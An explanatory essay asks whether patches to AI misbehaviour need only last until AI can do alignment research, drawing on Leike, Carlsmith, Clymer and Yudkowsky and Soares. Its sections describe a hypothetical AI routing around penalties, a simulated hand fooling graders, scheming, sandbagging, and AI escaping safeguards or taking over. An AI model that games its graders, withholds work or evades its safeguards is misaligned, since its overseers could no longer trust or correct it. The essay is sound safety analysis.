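# Must AI safety patches hold only until AI can do alignment research?

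## What does it mean to say that patches only need to hold for a while?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw. The main method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. RLHF helps a good deal but leaves many faults. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to a model a hundred times its size without this training. But they also reported that InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, gave false answers and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

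Developers largely deal with such faults one at a time. A *patch* is a change meant to remove a fault they have seen or foreseen, such as new training examples, a penalty, a written rule, or a filter. This leads to iterative fixing, in which they release a model, watch what goes wrong, patch it, and apply what they learned to the next model.

A small case from ordinary use shows the routine. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, one of its training scores had favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them, and the habit had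 spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the score and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit. So OpenAI added a rule to the standing instructions of Codex, its coding tool. As quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the rule was "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless the user's question plainly calls for them.

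The rule hides the habit but leaves it in the model, and OpenAI has published a command that removes the rule for users who want the goblins back. The habit returned because its cause was still there, which is a mild kind of recurrence. No one saw the model switch to trolls after goblins were banned; OpenAI found the trolls and pigeons while investigating the training data. The classic argument against patching concerns a worse kind of recurrence, in which the patch itself shapes what goes wrong next.

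### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, presents the usual form of the argument. If a system searches for the best option by some criterion and its developers block that option, the next-best option is likely to be the most similar one that doesn't trigger the block.

Arbital illustrates this with a system whose goal is human happiness, defined over states of the brain. The story grants the programmers a lot. They can see the system's plans in advance, it does not deceive them, and it lets them edit its goal. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power, the range of options it can conceive of widens, and one of the new options is to give people heroin. They catch the plan in time and attach a penalty of 100 points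 to it. Then it goes on:

| The programmers penalise | The best remaining option becomes |
|---|---|
| the AI giving people heroin | giving them cocaine |
| every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs | inventing a happiness drug that is not on the schedule |
| the AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | building a separate machine that gives them heroin |
| machines in general doing so | paying humans to do it |
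| anyone giving people such drugs against their will (sparing the better psychiatric hospitals) | an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | taking out the garbage again |

All seems well, and the system keeps getting more intelligent until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and look after the twitching bodies. The penalties are all still in force, but none of them covers this option.

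A little notation shows where the trouble sits. Write $U_i$ for the system's utility function in round $i$ (the function that scores its options) and $\Pi_i$ for the set of options it can conceive of at that point. It picks

$$X_i = \arg\max_{x \in \Pi_i} U_i(x).$$

The programmers dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty $P_i$, which is negative on the options they want to exclude, giving $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. The new function has an acceptable optimum, $X_i^*$, over the old set $\Pi_i$, so the patch appears to work, but the programmers have tested it only on that set. When the set grows to $\Pi_{i+1}$, the optimum moves to some $X_{i+1}$ that is very similar to $X_i$ and just outside the options that $P_i$ penalizes. The new optimum is so close to $X_i$ because the penalty lowered the score of certain options without changing what made them score well.

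Arbital lists three preconditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever serves a goal, so that it can choose a substitute for $X$ for the same reason it chose $X$. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can list all the neighbours of a blocked option. The real world is rich in this sense, but in tic-tac-toe one can check every square and be sure that none works almost like the centre. Third, the developers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to patch its idea of good play move by move. Human values have no such definition. Even the set of molecules covered by the word "poisonous" has a hugely complicated shape, and "happiness, but not the horrible kind" is presumably more complicated.

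A companion entry, *Patch resistant*, traces such difficulties to two sources. Sometimes the unwanted behaviour serves almost any goal, as staying switched on does, so blocking one route to it leaves others open. Sometimes the behaviour people want is too complicated to capture in a short description. The entry also explains why competence might grow smoothly while good behaviour does not. Skills seem to share a core, so a system that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem on its own could probably work out Gödel's theorem without further help. Values, on this view, have many independent parts, and getting one right does not correct the others. *Patch resistant* therefore expects a system patched until it works at one level of capability to fail at a higher one. It describes such problems as resistant to simple fixes, but not as unsolvable.

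A loose precedent dates from the early 1980s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a naval wargame with designs from his program Eurisko. One design used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow the exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one of the new loopholes allowed a design in which a damaged ship sank itself to preserve the fleet's agility. Lenat worked alongside the program, so this is evidence about a person and a search procedure together, in a game with written rules, which is why it fits the preconditions well.

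How well a modern language model fits them is less clear. A commenter on the Arbital entry, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, agreed that "maximise this, minus some penalties" looked doomed and concluded that sensible people would not build it. The reply was that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich space whatever their designers intended. Nobody writes down a utility function for a chatbot, but training might still produce a model that searches for ways to serve a goal, and we can't tell from the training method whether it has. The goblins look like a habit rather than a goal.

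Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* addresses the same problem and suggests an approach closer to how developers now work. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and the pattern continues with other colours. Armstrong proposed treating the patches as examples and having the robot learn what they have in common. Ideally, a system that had seen "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey orders from a drunk human" would infer that it should not imprison small children either. He left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough, and whether the system might learn "manipulate the human" instead.

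The comments under his post sharpen that second worry. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data. This helps in the vase example, since "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours, but it causes problems wherever the unwanted rule is simpler. If people give reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" may fit the data better than any rule about kindness. In a later reply there, apparently his own, Armstrong wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't say which part he had given up. The goblins are also relevant to his proposal because they spread by generalisation, which he hoped to use.

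### The claim, and two others that resemble it

Some alignment researchers reply that even if patches fail as capability grows, as predicted, they only need to last until AI systems can take over alignment research. Those systems could then look for something better than patches.

In every round of the happiness story but the last, the programmers notice the bad plan and correct it. Arbital allows that the story might not end in disaster if the system kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing and accepted edits, though it adds that nobody should want to rely on this. Saying that patches only need to hold for a while amounts to betting that a system able to do alignment research will arrive while the programmers can still make corrections. So "for a while" means a range of capability more than a number of months. The patches must hold from today's models to the first ones that can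 do the research, and then until the research is done. The bet could fail at the outset. Leike, Schulman and Wu listed as a limitation of their own plan that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment.

People often confuse this claim with the view that patching will always suffice, but the claim's best-known advocates reject that view. In a 2023 interview, Daniel Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he shared the widespread belief that RLHF "just won't scale", because it assumes that humans understand in detail what the system is doing. Others come close to the stronger view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He expects current methods to be enough, since developers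 can fail many times and learn from each failure. His position requires fixes to keep pace indefinitely. Leike's requires them to keep pace only up to a certain point, but it also requires the AI's research to succeed.

The claim also doesn't imply that alignment is already solved. Leike's most optimistic essay is titled *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In it he wrote that simple interventions steer current models very effectively, but that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. He called the problem unsolved for models whose actions people no longer understand. Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, takes much the same view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*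 (2026) adds that alignment has been improving along with capability, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that capability brings. The first step of the claim requires good behaviour in today's models, and people who accept that can still disagree about the later steps.

### Where the idea came from

Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in a March 2022 post about an "MVP for alignment", which a later forum post, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, dates and quotes. In software, an MVP, or "minimal viable product", is the simplest version of a product that does the job. An alignment MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research that aligns more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts or aligned in every respect. Leike saw from the start that such a system might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress in general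 more than it speeds up alignment.

By August 2022 the idea had become one of the three parts of OpenAI's published approach, alongside human feedback and AI assistance for human evaluators. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that they knew of no solution that would keep working at every level of capability and thought one would be very hard to find, so they aimed for a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people could.

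The best-known version followed in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would have 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date and four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI said current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The team's immediate goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that would do alignment research largely by itself and that OpenAI could run in great numbers.

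Leike told Filan that the AI would take over tasks one kind at a time, until it did perhaps 99% or 99.9% of them. Before starting on superintelligence, it would work out how to align the next version of itself. That version would do the same for its successor, and so on.

Leike also acknowledged that a clever system might present its results and techniques so that people who adopted them would be handing it more power. This is a form of *scheming*, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective while appearing to cooperate. Scheming matters most around the *hand-off*, the point after which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. Leike wanted people to stay in the loop permanently, even long after they had stopped understanding everything the systems did, so the plan as he described it stops short of a complete hand-off. It is unclear how much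 people could contribute in that position.

The idea has since spread beyond the company where it started. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues for trying extremely hard to make it work, because building superintelligence safely may take a great deal of labour in very little time. Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, said of the plan in 2026, "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly". In a research report the same year, Anthropic wrote that leading developers may eventually let AI agents automate alignment research, and tested such agents on a narrow version of the job, repairing common faults like deception and sycophancy.

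The target has shifted. In 2022, Leike required only that the system speed up alignment research. Carlsmith keeps the name "alignment MVP" but reserves it for systems that do safe research at or above the level of top human experts. Leike's 2026 version requires a model that is as good as his own team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do that research well. An assistant that writes code for human researchers would partly meet the 2022 target but fall far short of the other two. Patches that were good enough for the assistant might not be good enough for systems that meet those targets.

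## Why might temporary fixes be enough?

Relying on temporary patches will work only if four separate things are true. Advocates of this strategy seldom list them one by one, but most disputes about it concern one of the four.

1. Some AI system can do alignment research as well as human experts.
2. At that level of capability, patches still keep the system safe enough to use.
3. People can get this research out of the system and put it to use.
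4. The research is good enough to align the next, more capable system, whose research is good enough to align the one after that, and so on upward.

Premises 1 and 2 have to be true of the same system at the same time. A chatbot that behaves well but can't do research satisfies only premise 2, and an AI that does excellent research but deceives its developers satisfies only premise 1. Premise 4 works like mathematical induction, in that a repeatable step leads from each trustworthy system to the next. Patches have to supply the first trustworthy system.

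### Leike's reasons

In a 2022 post, Leike argued that people can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may be outside that share. Leike thought that building a system to speed up alignment research was a more modest goal.

Premise 1 is easier to satisfy because such a system needn't surpass the best human experts. Machines work faster than people and can try many things at once. Leike asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model, and then the best of a million. Somebody would still have to find the best idea among the million, but he thought this was easier than coming up with it. He also thought the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, so a system that could do the work would let an organisation make progress by buying more computing power.

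The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, writing as joshc (2025), later put numbers on this advantage in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. He imagined 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed, and thought they could do far more in months than the whole field has done so far. A month of this would provide about 8,300 researcher-years of labour, but only ten months of consecutive thought. The second figure matters more if alignment depends on long chains of ideas, each of which must wait for the one before. Clymer called this objection plausible, but thought it also plausible that the limit on consecutive thought doesn't matter much. He added that the AI systems might gain some time by arranging a short pause in AI development.

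Premise 2 is also easier to meet because Leike's system doesn't have to be fully aligned. He wrote that it could be very helpful without any contact with the real world or the open internet, and that it needn't reveal everything it knows as long as it sometimes says something useful. A developer could therefore tolerate faults that would be unacceptable in a system with real power. This reasoning fits the research assistant Leike had in mind in 2022 better than the expert-level researchers of later versions. A system can suggest ideas in isolation, but it needs computers, code and other models to run its own experiments.

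Vladimir Nesov accepts part of this, even though he thinks an AI takeover is very likely if superintelligence comes soon. He commented under Clymer's post that which projects early systems work on probably matters more than how aligned those systems are. He pointed out that companies don't worry much about whether their employees share their deepest values.

Leike gave his main reason for premise 4 in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He doubted that anybody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and said that perhaps no one alive today could figure it out. But he thought nobody had to, because aligning the next generation, or "GPT-N+1", is a substantially easier problem. He argued that if people can solve that problem, so can an AI system as smart as they are. Repeating this step gives the chain of successors he had described to Filan.

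The argument is strong for the first round and weaker for later ones. An AI that matches human researchers in every relevant way can do what they can do, almost by definition. In the second round, though, a system somewhat better than humans has to align one that is better still, and human success is no longer direct evidence that it can. Human success would show that a system at one level of capability can align one at the next level, but Premise 4 requires this at every level up to superintelligence.

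Leike also set the condition that, at each step, developers must have made enough progress to be confident that the next system is aligned enough to use for alignment research. An aligned system doesn't meet this condition if nobody can tell that it's aligned.

He expected AI systems that can do machine-learning research to arrive whether or not OpenAI built them, so his team there left premise 1 to the rest of the industry. He saw the team's job as premise 2, making those systems trustworthy enough to use by the time they arrived.

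### Carlsmith's comparison of two paths

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith made a more formal case that the detour through an alignment MVP is worth taking. He compared two paths. On the "humans-only path", people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence with only their own labour. On the "alignment MVP path", people first build an alignment MVP in his demanding sense, a safe researcher at expert level, and then use it to get the rest of the way. His argument has three steps:

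- An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, because it would do the research safely and better than any human. So an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and people who could build the superintelligence could build the MVP.
- An MVP does alignment research better or more efficiently than people do. So people who could get to an aligned superintelligence alone could also get there with an MVP's help.
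- Therefore, if the humans-only path is open, the MVP path is open too. The reverse doesn't follow, since people might manage to build an MVP without being able to build an aligned superintelligence directly.

This is a dominance argument, in which one option does at least as well as the other in every case and better in some. Carlsmith used to judge how hard alignment was by asking how hard it would be for humans to solve without AI help, but he came to think this was the wrong question.

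The first step is close to true by definition, but it matters only if systems weaker than a superintelligence also qualify as MVPs, because a developer who must first build an aligned superintelligence has gained nothing. Carlsmith therefore assumes that weaker systems qualify and are no harder to make safe. There is some reason to believe him. Leike agreed with his interviewer at 80,000 Hours that a system around human level would have fewer ways to trick people, and that its reasoning might be easier to follow.

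But building AI help first isn't justified just because it's no harder than doing the whole task. Carlsmith points out that nobody should build a robot only to fold one basket of clothes. Building the AI first makes sense when the task is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building it is much easier than doing the whole task. Carlsmith thinks alignment meets these conditions, but he acknowledges that people can dispute the last one, because almost all of the difficulty might lie in safely automating top-level research. That would leave little for the MVP to do afterwards.

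Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring difficulties of its own. In a reply under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he wrote that a superintelligence would be more likely to scheme, better at corrupting the tests people run on it, and harder to contain and supervise. More new difficulties above the level of the MVP would make the MVP easier by comparison, but would also make the argument depend more on premise 4.

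The MVP's ability also matters. If it only matches top experts and works faster, it gives people a speed-up rather than a more fundamental advantage, as Carlsmith notes, so it couldn't achieve anything that humans couldn't achieve with enough time. The MVP has to be at least somewhat better than the best humans to succeed where humans alone would fail for lack of insight.

The biggest limitation of the dominance argument is that it compares what people could achieve on each path and leaves out what might go wrong along the way. An MVP is safe by definition, so a developer who builds a system that only seems safe has left the MVP path without noticing, and now has an untrustworthy collaborator that the humans-only path would never have introduced. Carlsmith recognises that much of the resistance to the plan comes from this risk. Many critics think a workable MVP would take more human progress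 on alignment than the plan's advocates intend to make first. They don't insist that humans do everything, and the classic picture of the future among alignment researchers already included automated alignment research, in the form of a "seed AI" that improves itself while keeping its goals intact.

A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised a related worry, suspecting an unintentional "shell game" over which alignment work happens before the MVP and which happens after. Carlsmith's MVP does all the intellectual tasks of alignment research. But he says its safety may depend on human supervision, and he suggests elsewhere that AI systems might contribute through limited tasks with short-term targets. An AI that only does short tasks doesn't make sure that the pieces add up to a workable plan, which is also part of alignment research. One could easily picture a modest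 assistant when asking whether patches can keep the system safe, and a full replacement for human experts when asking whether its work will suffice, in which case premises 2 and 4 would be true of two different systems.

Carlsmith replied that readers could treat the MVP as a system ready for hand-off, able to make and pursue coherent long-term plans, and that his analysis would hardly change. This answers the charge, but it weakens one of his reasons for hoping that early research systems won't scheme. That reason is that they may not need long-term goals, which is less plausible for a system that pursues long-term plans. He added that judging a long-term plan needn't involve caring about its aim, since a person could spend five minutes judging one in exchange for a piece of candy.

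The same commenter pointed to a deeper disagreement with Carlsmith, who is cautiously optimistic that people can build an MVP without major conceptual advances of the kind that no experiment can check. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which may not require much new physics. If an MVP needed more conceptual advances of this kind than humans could supply, the help would have to come from AI short of an MVP, or the plan would be circular. The commenter did not share Carlsmith's optimism but allowed that the two of them might be picturing MVPs of different ability.

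### Does research ability arrive before danger?

The best-known objection to the plan is that premises 1 and 2 can't both be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. They hold that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem and would say so if it were honest. In their view, an AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody should build or trust such an AI before the problem is solved.

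In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the solutions people discuss when they tackle alignment directly tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to craft it. Scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years, and Yudkowsky and Soares think any AI able to develop that understanding would also be smart enough to be dangerous, strategic and deceptive. The subject matter adds to the danger. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky said that an AI working on alignment has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways in which AI could go wrong. Carlsmith agrees that this makes alignment research riskier to automate than a narrower science. But models trained on internet text are exposed to all these topics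 anyway, and he thinks the extra risk is worth taking.

The seventy-year record of AI research is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows what fairly small numbers of people achieved at human speed, mostly while trying to make machines more capable. If the obstacle was a lack of labour, thousands of fast AI copies might overcome it. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it was a lack of insight, in which case more copies of the same quality might not help.

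Clymer thinks it would be enough to have agents that people can trust with machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert about a year. The research system would not have to surpass anyone. Developers might have to run thousands of these agents together, and collectively they might be smarter than any genius. But each would still be doing the kind of work it was trained on, and Clymer sees no strong reason why an agent that follows instructions on one set of year-long tasks would stop following them on a similar set.

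Clymer thinks the first research systems don't need to pass what he calls the "god emperor test". A system passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when given absolute power, and he thinks most humans would fail. He accepts that these first systems might be able to seize absolute power if they tried. But to try, they would have to break their instructions in the middle of a task much like the ones they had trained on, and he thinks this is far less likely than misbehaviour in a wholly new situation.

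Vaniver, a commenter under Clymer's post, objected that this assumes alignment is solved from the start. Training rewards what graders can see, and graders can be wrong. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than holding one and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. Vaniver asked readers to imagine the same thing happening with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work. Another commenter doubted that year-long research was such a modest requirement. A person who does a year of valuable research constantly uses general problem-solving skills, and an AI with those skills could ask itself why it was doing the research.

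Yudkowsky and Soares have made a similar point about reflection, which Carlsmith sums up as "if science then scheming". On this view, serious research requires a mind to keep asking what it is really trying to do, and an AI that asks this will discover that its goals differ from its developers'. Carlsmith doesn't try to refute the argument at length, but he notes that it implies strong predictions about what science AI can do without scheming. An AI that did first-rate science over long periods with no sign of scheming would count against it, though the evidence would have to rule out hidden scheming.

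He expects that if highly capable AI comes soon, the first systems able to do the research will resemble current models, which he thought in 2025 were very unlikely to be scheming. If he is wrong, developers might still detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, they might get useful work from schemers under strict control. He says this last idea "should scare us", and that if things are heading that way, the first response should be to look for a different plan, such as holding back AI development.

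Much of this dispute is about which of two abilities AI systems will gain first. Let $R$ be the level of capability at which a system can do expert-level alignment research, and let $D$ be the level at which it could defeat the safeguards around it if it tried.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on two expectations. The first is that $D \le R$, so any system good enough to do the research is already good enough to escape control. The second is that such a system would be inclined to escape, since one that could defeat its safeguards but had no wish to would still be usable.

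Carlsmith expects the converse, $R \le D$. He thinks an AI able to cause a loss of human control would also be able to do top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually or risk losing control of its own successors. So somebody will probably have a capable enough research system for at least some time before control is lost. But both expectations could be true, in which case $R$ and $D$ would be equal and developers would never have a useful researcher that they could reliably contain. For the plan to be safe, there must also be either a gap between $R$ and $D$ that is wide enough to work in, or a system that doesn't want to escape.

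Clymer's argument depends least on the order, because he allows that $D$ may come early and relies on the agents' tendency to follow instructions.

Treating $R$ and $D$ as points on one scale is also a simplification. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggested that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's level of ability would have a better chance of taking control than of doing alignment research. Stalin was good at gaining and keeping power, which is a different skill from machine-learning research. Carlsmith conceded that some AIs might be able to take over but not to do the research, although he doesn't regard this as the central case. The commenter added that human restrictions would slow down the AIs doing the research, but not AIs that had escaped. Carlsmith agreed that this would be an advantage for the escaped AIs, but pointed out that they would first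 have to escape and that, like humans, they would want any successors to share their goals.

$D$ also depends partly on what people do. Better monitoring and tighter limits on what a system can reach raise the skill it needs to escape, and carelessness lowers it. So safety research is useful even before anyone knows how far apart the two levels are.

All of this assumes that capability grows gradually enough for AI that can do research to arrive before superintelligence, which may not happen. Another commenter observed that humans built AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level, without first building a human-level AI researcher to help. A new learning algorithm might reach superhuman ability in the real world the same way. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* (a forum post whose title refers to the OpenAI team) also raises the possibility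 that a single training run could go straight to superhuman AI, leaving no period in which AI could help with alignment. Carlsmith said he had perhaps taken the more gradual route too much for granted.

### Some kinds of research may come earlier than others

Using a single value of $R$ is also a problem because alignment research includes very different kinds of work. AI systems will probably first master the kinds that people can most easily check, since developers can train a system on whatever they can score.

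On that reasoning, AI would probably automate capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, before alignment research. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* points out that AI has already helped to speed up matrix multiplication and design computer chips, and that human researchers have advanced much faster on capabilities than on understanding what happens inside models. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave a more basic reason. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or by the output of chips and electricity, and they can recover from a failed attempt. For alignment they have only fallible human judgement, and some failures may be permanent. The commenter called this an "irreducible logical risk", because if capabilities research is easier to automate, hard work on automating alignment can't change that.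 Carlsmith thought it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate.

If it's true, premise 2 has less time to hold than comparing $R$ and $D$ alone suggests, because automated capabilities research would bring $D$ closer while alignment research was still going at human speed. One commenter on *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* replied that a company could set this objection aside if it had a lead over its rivals and was really trying to make the plan work. Presumably, it would put the capable systems to work on alignment and hold back the rest.

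Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, such as training a model to have a hidden fault and testing whether auditors can find it, from conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy or deciding what "agency" means. Experiments can show that an empirical claim is wrong, but people can check conceptual work only by thinking and arguing about it, and philosophy and futurology suggest that they often fail to agree. So he expects empirical alignment research to be about as easy to automate as biology or physics, and perhaps easier in some ways, since researchers can examine a model much more freely than a living brain and can run experiments at computer speed. He worries more about automating conceptual research.

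A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* disputed this division. The commenter had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers, and had found one measurement of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The commenter said that one measurement rested on a mistaken assumption about what was being measured, and that spotting this takes conceptual thought, so an AI that is bad at conceptual thinking would also be bad at ordinary science. Carlsmith agreed that all science involves conceptual thinking, but said that his distinction was about how to check an idea once someone has had it, and that experiments could probably check the commenter's explanation.

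Suppose his expectation about the order is right, and write $R_e$ for the level at which AI can do expert empirical work and $R_c$ for the level at which it can do expert conceptual work. The awkward case is

$$R_e < D < R_c.$$

Developers could then safely automate the empirical work, but by the time AI could do the conceptual work, it could also defeat the safeguards. Carlsmith's plan is to use the period between $R_e$ and $D$ to change this. Automated researchers would run huge numbers of experiments on how models behave, how to read their internal workings and how to detect scheming. If that went well, the safeguards would get stronger and $D$ would move up. Developers would also have better reasons to trust the systems that do conceptual work later, whether or not those systems could escape. Whether this is enough depends on how long the period lasts and how much conceptual work people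 need to use it well, which neither Carlsmith nor his critics claim to know.

A commenter on *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* also expects AI to speed up practical alignment work while the theory of agents lags behind. The lag worries this commenter less than it worries most people, because they have come to suspect that the traditional theory won't matter much. On that view, $R_e$ is the only threshold that matters, but it is nearly irrelevant for Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the solution requires a deep understanding of intelligence.

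Premise 3 can fail even if a system is capable and has no wish to deceive anyone. Carlsmith mentions two ordinary reasons. Alignment is a young field, so there are few good examples for an AI to learn from and few experts to give it feedback. AI also tends to be good at tasks that developers have put a lot of tedious, task-specific effort into, and they might not put that effort into alignment. A scheming system might also *sandbag*, which means deliberately withholding good work. Somebody also has to tell the system's good research from the bad.

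### From one system to the next

Clymer gives the most concrete account of how premise 4 might work. Suppose developers have agents that can do research tasks of about 12 months, and the developers can check that these agents follow instructions. They ask the agents to build a system that reliably follows instructions on 24-month tasks. Then they ask that system to build one that people can trust with work beyond machine learning, such as leadership or diplomacy. Each system only has to build a somewhat better one. After many rounds, the result might be far more capable than the first agents and follow instructions in many more situations. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partial alignment leads to stronger alignment. Human researchers would only have to get the first system into the basin.

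The obvious difficulty is how an agent that can only do twelve-month tasks could train one to do 24-month tasks. For the chain to work, building a trustworthy 24-month agent must itself be a twelve-month task. Clymer suggests two ways around this. Many twelve-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month agent, or they could use questions whose answers they have and the trainee doesn't. For example, they could collect hard forecasting problems from historical data and grade the trainee's predictions against what actually happened. That would work well for questions that history has already settled. But nobody already knows whether a new kind of AI will stay trustworthy once it has more power, so for the most important questions the agents would have to rely on grading each other's work.

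Clymer also argues that the problem needn't get harder from one generation to the next, because no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself, and the AI labour available for oversight grows with capability. Some parts might even get easier, since an AI may be better than a person at interpreting another AI's internal workings if the two "think" in the same language.

Vaniver replied that different levels of capability bring different kinds of problems. A way to tell when a model is making up an answer, for example, would be a real improvement but would hardly help with the next problem, such as flattery. People who expect alignment to emerge gradually, as researchers correct thousands of particular mistakes, should expect fixes to fall short like this at every level of capability. Vaniver compared this to computer security, where programmers keep fixing holes but never come close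 to eliminating them, because new features keep creating more.

The objection is serious for anyone who relies on patches, but it concerns trust more than ability. Premise 4 requires that each system can find new fixes, not that old fixes work on new systems, and a good researcher can work on a problem it hasn't seen before. The harder question is whether the system will use this ability honestly when the work is unlike anything in its training. Clymer answers that each step takes the system only a little way from what it knows. Vaniver thought that even moving from checking a chatbot's manners to checking the safety of a new medicine was already a vast step.

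### If no amount of expert work is enough

The plan could also fail even if every AI system behaves perfectly, because expert-level work might not be enough to solve alignment. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares alignment to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels can eventually clear sand, but there may be solid rock underneath, meaning problems that only a genius could solve, and no amount of human-level AI labour would get through it. The post guesses that alignment has both layers, so AI systems would make progress on parts of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, but get stuck on deeper questions about agency and decision-making. It may even be impossible for one language model to fully understand another of similar ability, just as people can't completely understand each other's thoughts.

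Carlsmith counts this as a distinct way for the plan to fail only if top-level research can't solve the problem even by first building systems that are smarter than the best humans but not yet superintelligent. The problem would have to be too hard for those systems as well as for a larger number of top-level researchers, which makes the scenario somewhat less likely than the excavation image suggests. Still, he doesn't rule it out, partly because of how long disagreements about alignment have lasted. Yudkowsky has remarked that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, although both were honest and neither was an alien. If experts would still disagree after vastly more research, some of the people making the decisions could easily remain wrong about alignment.

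If neither humans nor an alignment MVP can solve the problem, Carlsmith sees two options: never building superintelligence, or improving the human researchers, for instance by emulating a person's whole brain on a computer. Such a researcher might be much better than people are now, and would plausibly start out with human values, which developers don't know how to give an AI. Carlsmith supports careful work on this, but expects that it would usually require a long slowdown in AI development. He also argues that anyone who prefers this approach to automation needs to explain why enhanced humans could solve a problem that even an alignment MVP couldn't.

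Carlsmith argues that automated research would still be worth having in this case, because it could produce evidence that the problem is this hard, and that evidence might persuade people to hold back. The evidence could be difficult to interpret, though. If extensive automated research failed to produce a solution, the problem might be out of reach, the systems might not have been good enough, or they might have withheld their best work.

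## How reliable would a patched system have to be?

How safe an AI system has to be depends on what people use it for, and especially on whether someone would catch a failure before it did lasting harm. A research assistant that invents a result wastes a few hours of someone's work. If people relied on a system with the same flaw to check that its successor was safe, an invented result could do permanent damage. Premise 2, that patches keep the research system safe enough to use, is therefore harder to meet for some uses than for others.

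### Assistant, supervised researcher, hand-off

The required reliability is lowest when people check all of an assistant's results before relying on them. Its developers can then tolerate many errors and even some dishonesty, as long as the checkers can recognise bad work and the assistant can only hand over results.

Checking AI research takes time. In a separate essay on replacing human safety researchers with AI, Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. Even at fifteen minutes per task, checking them would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. Clymer expects researchers in this position to become a "rubber stamp", who still approve each release but would not know if the agents were faking safety results. An organisation could therefore drift from checking an AI assistant's work to handing the research over to AI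 without deciding to, and still be relying on patches that were reliable enough only when people checked the work.

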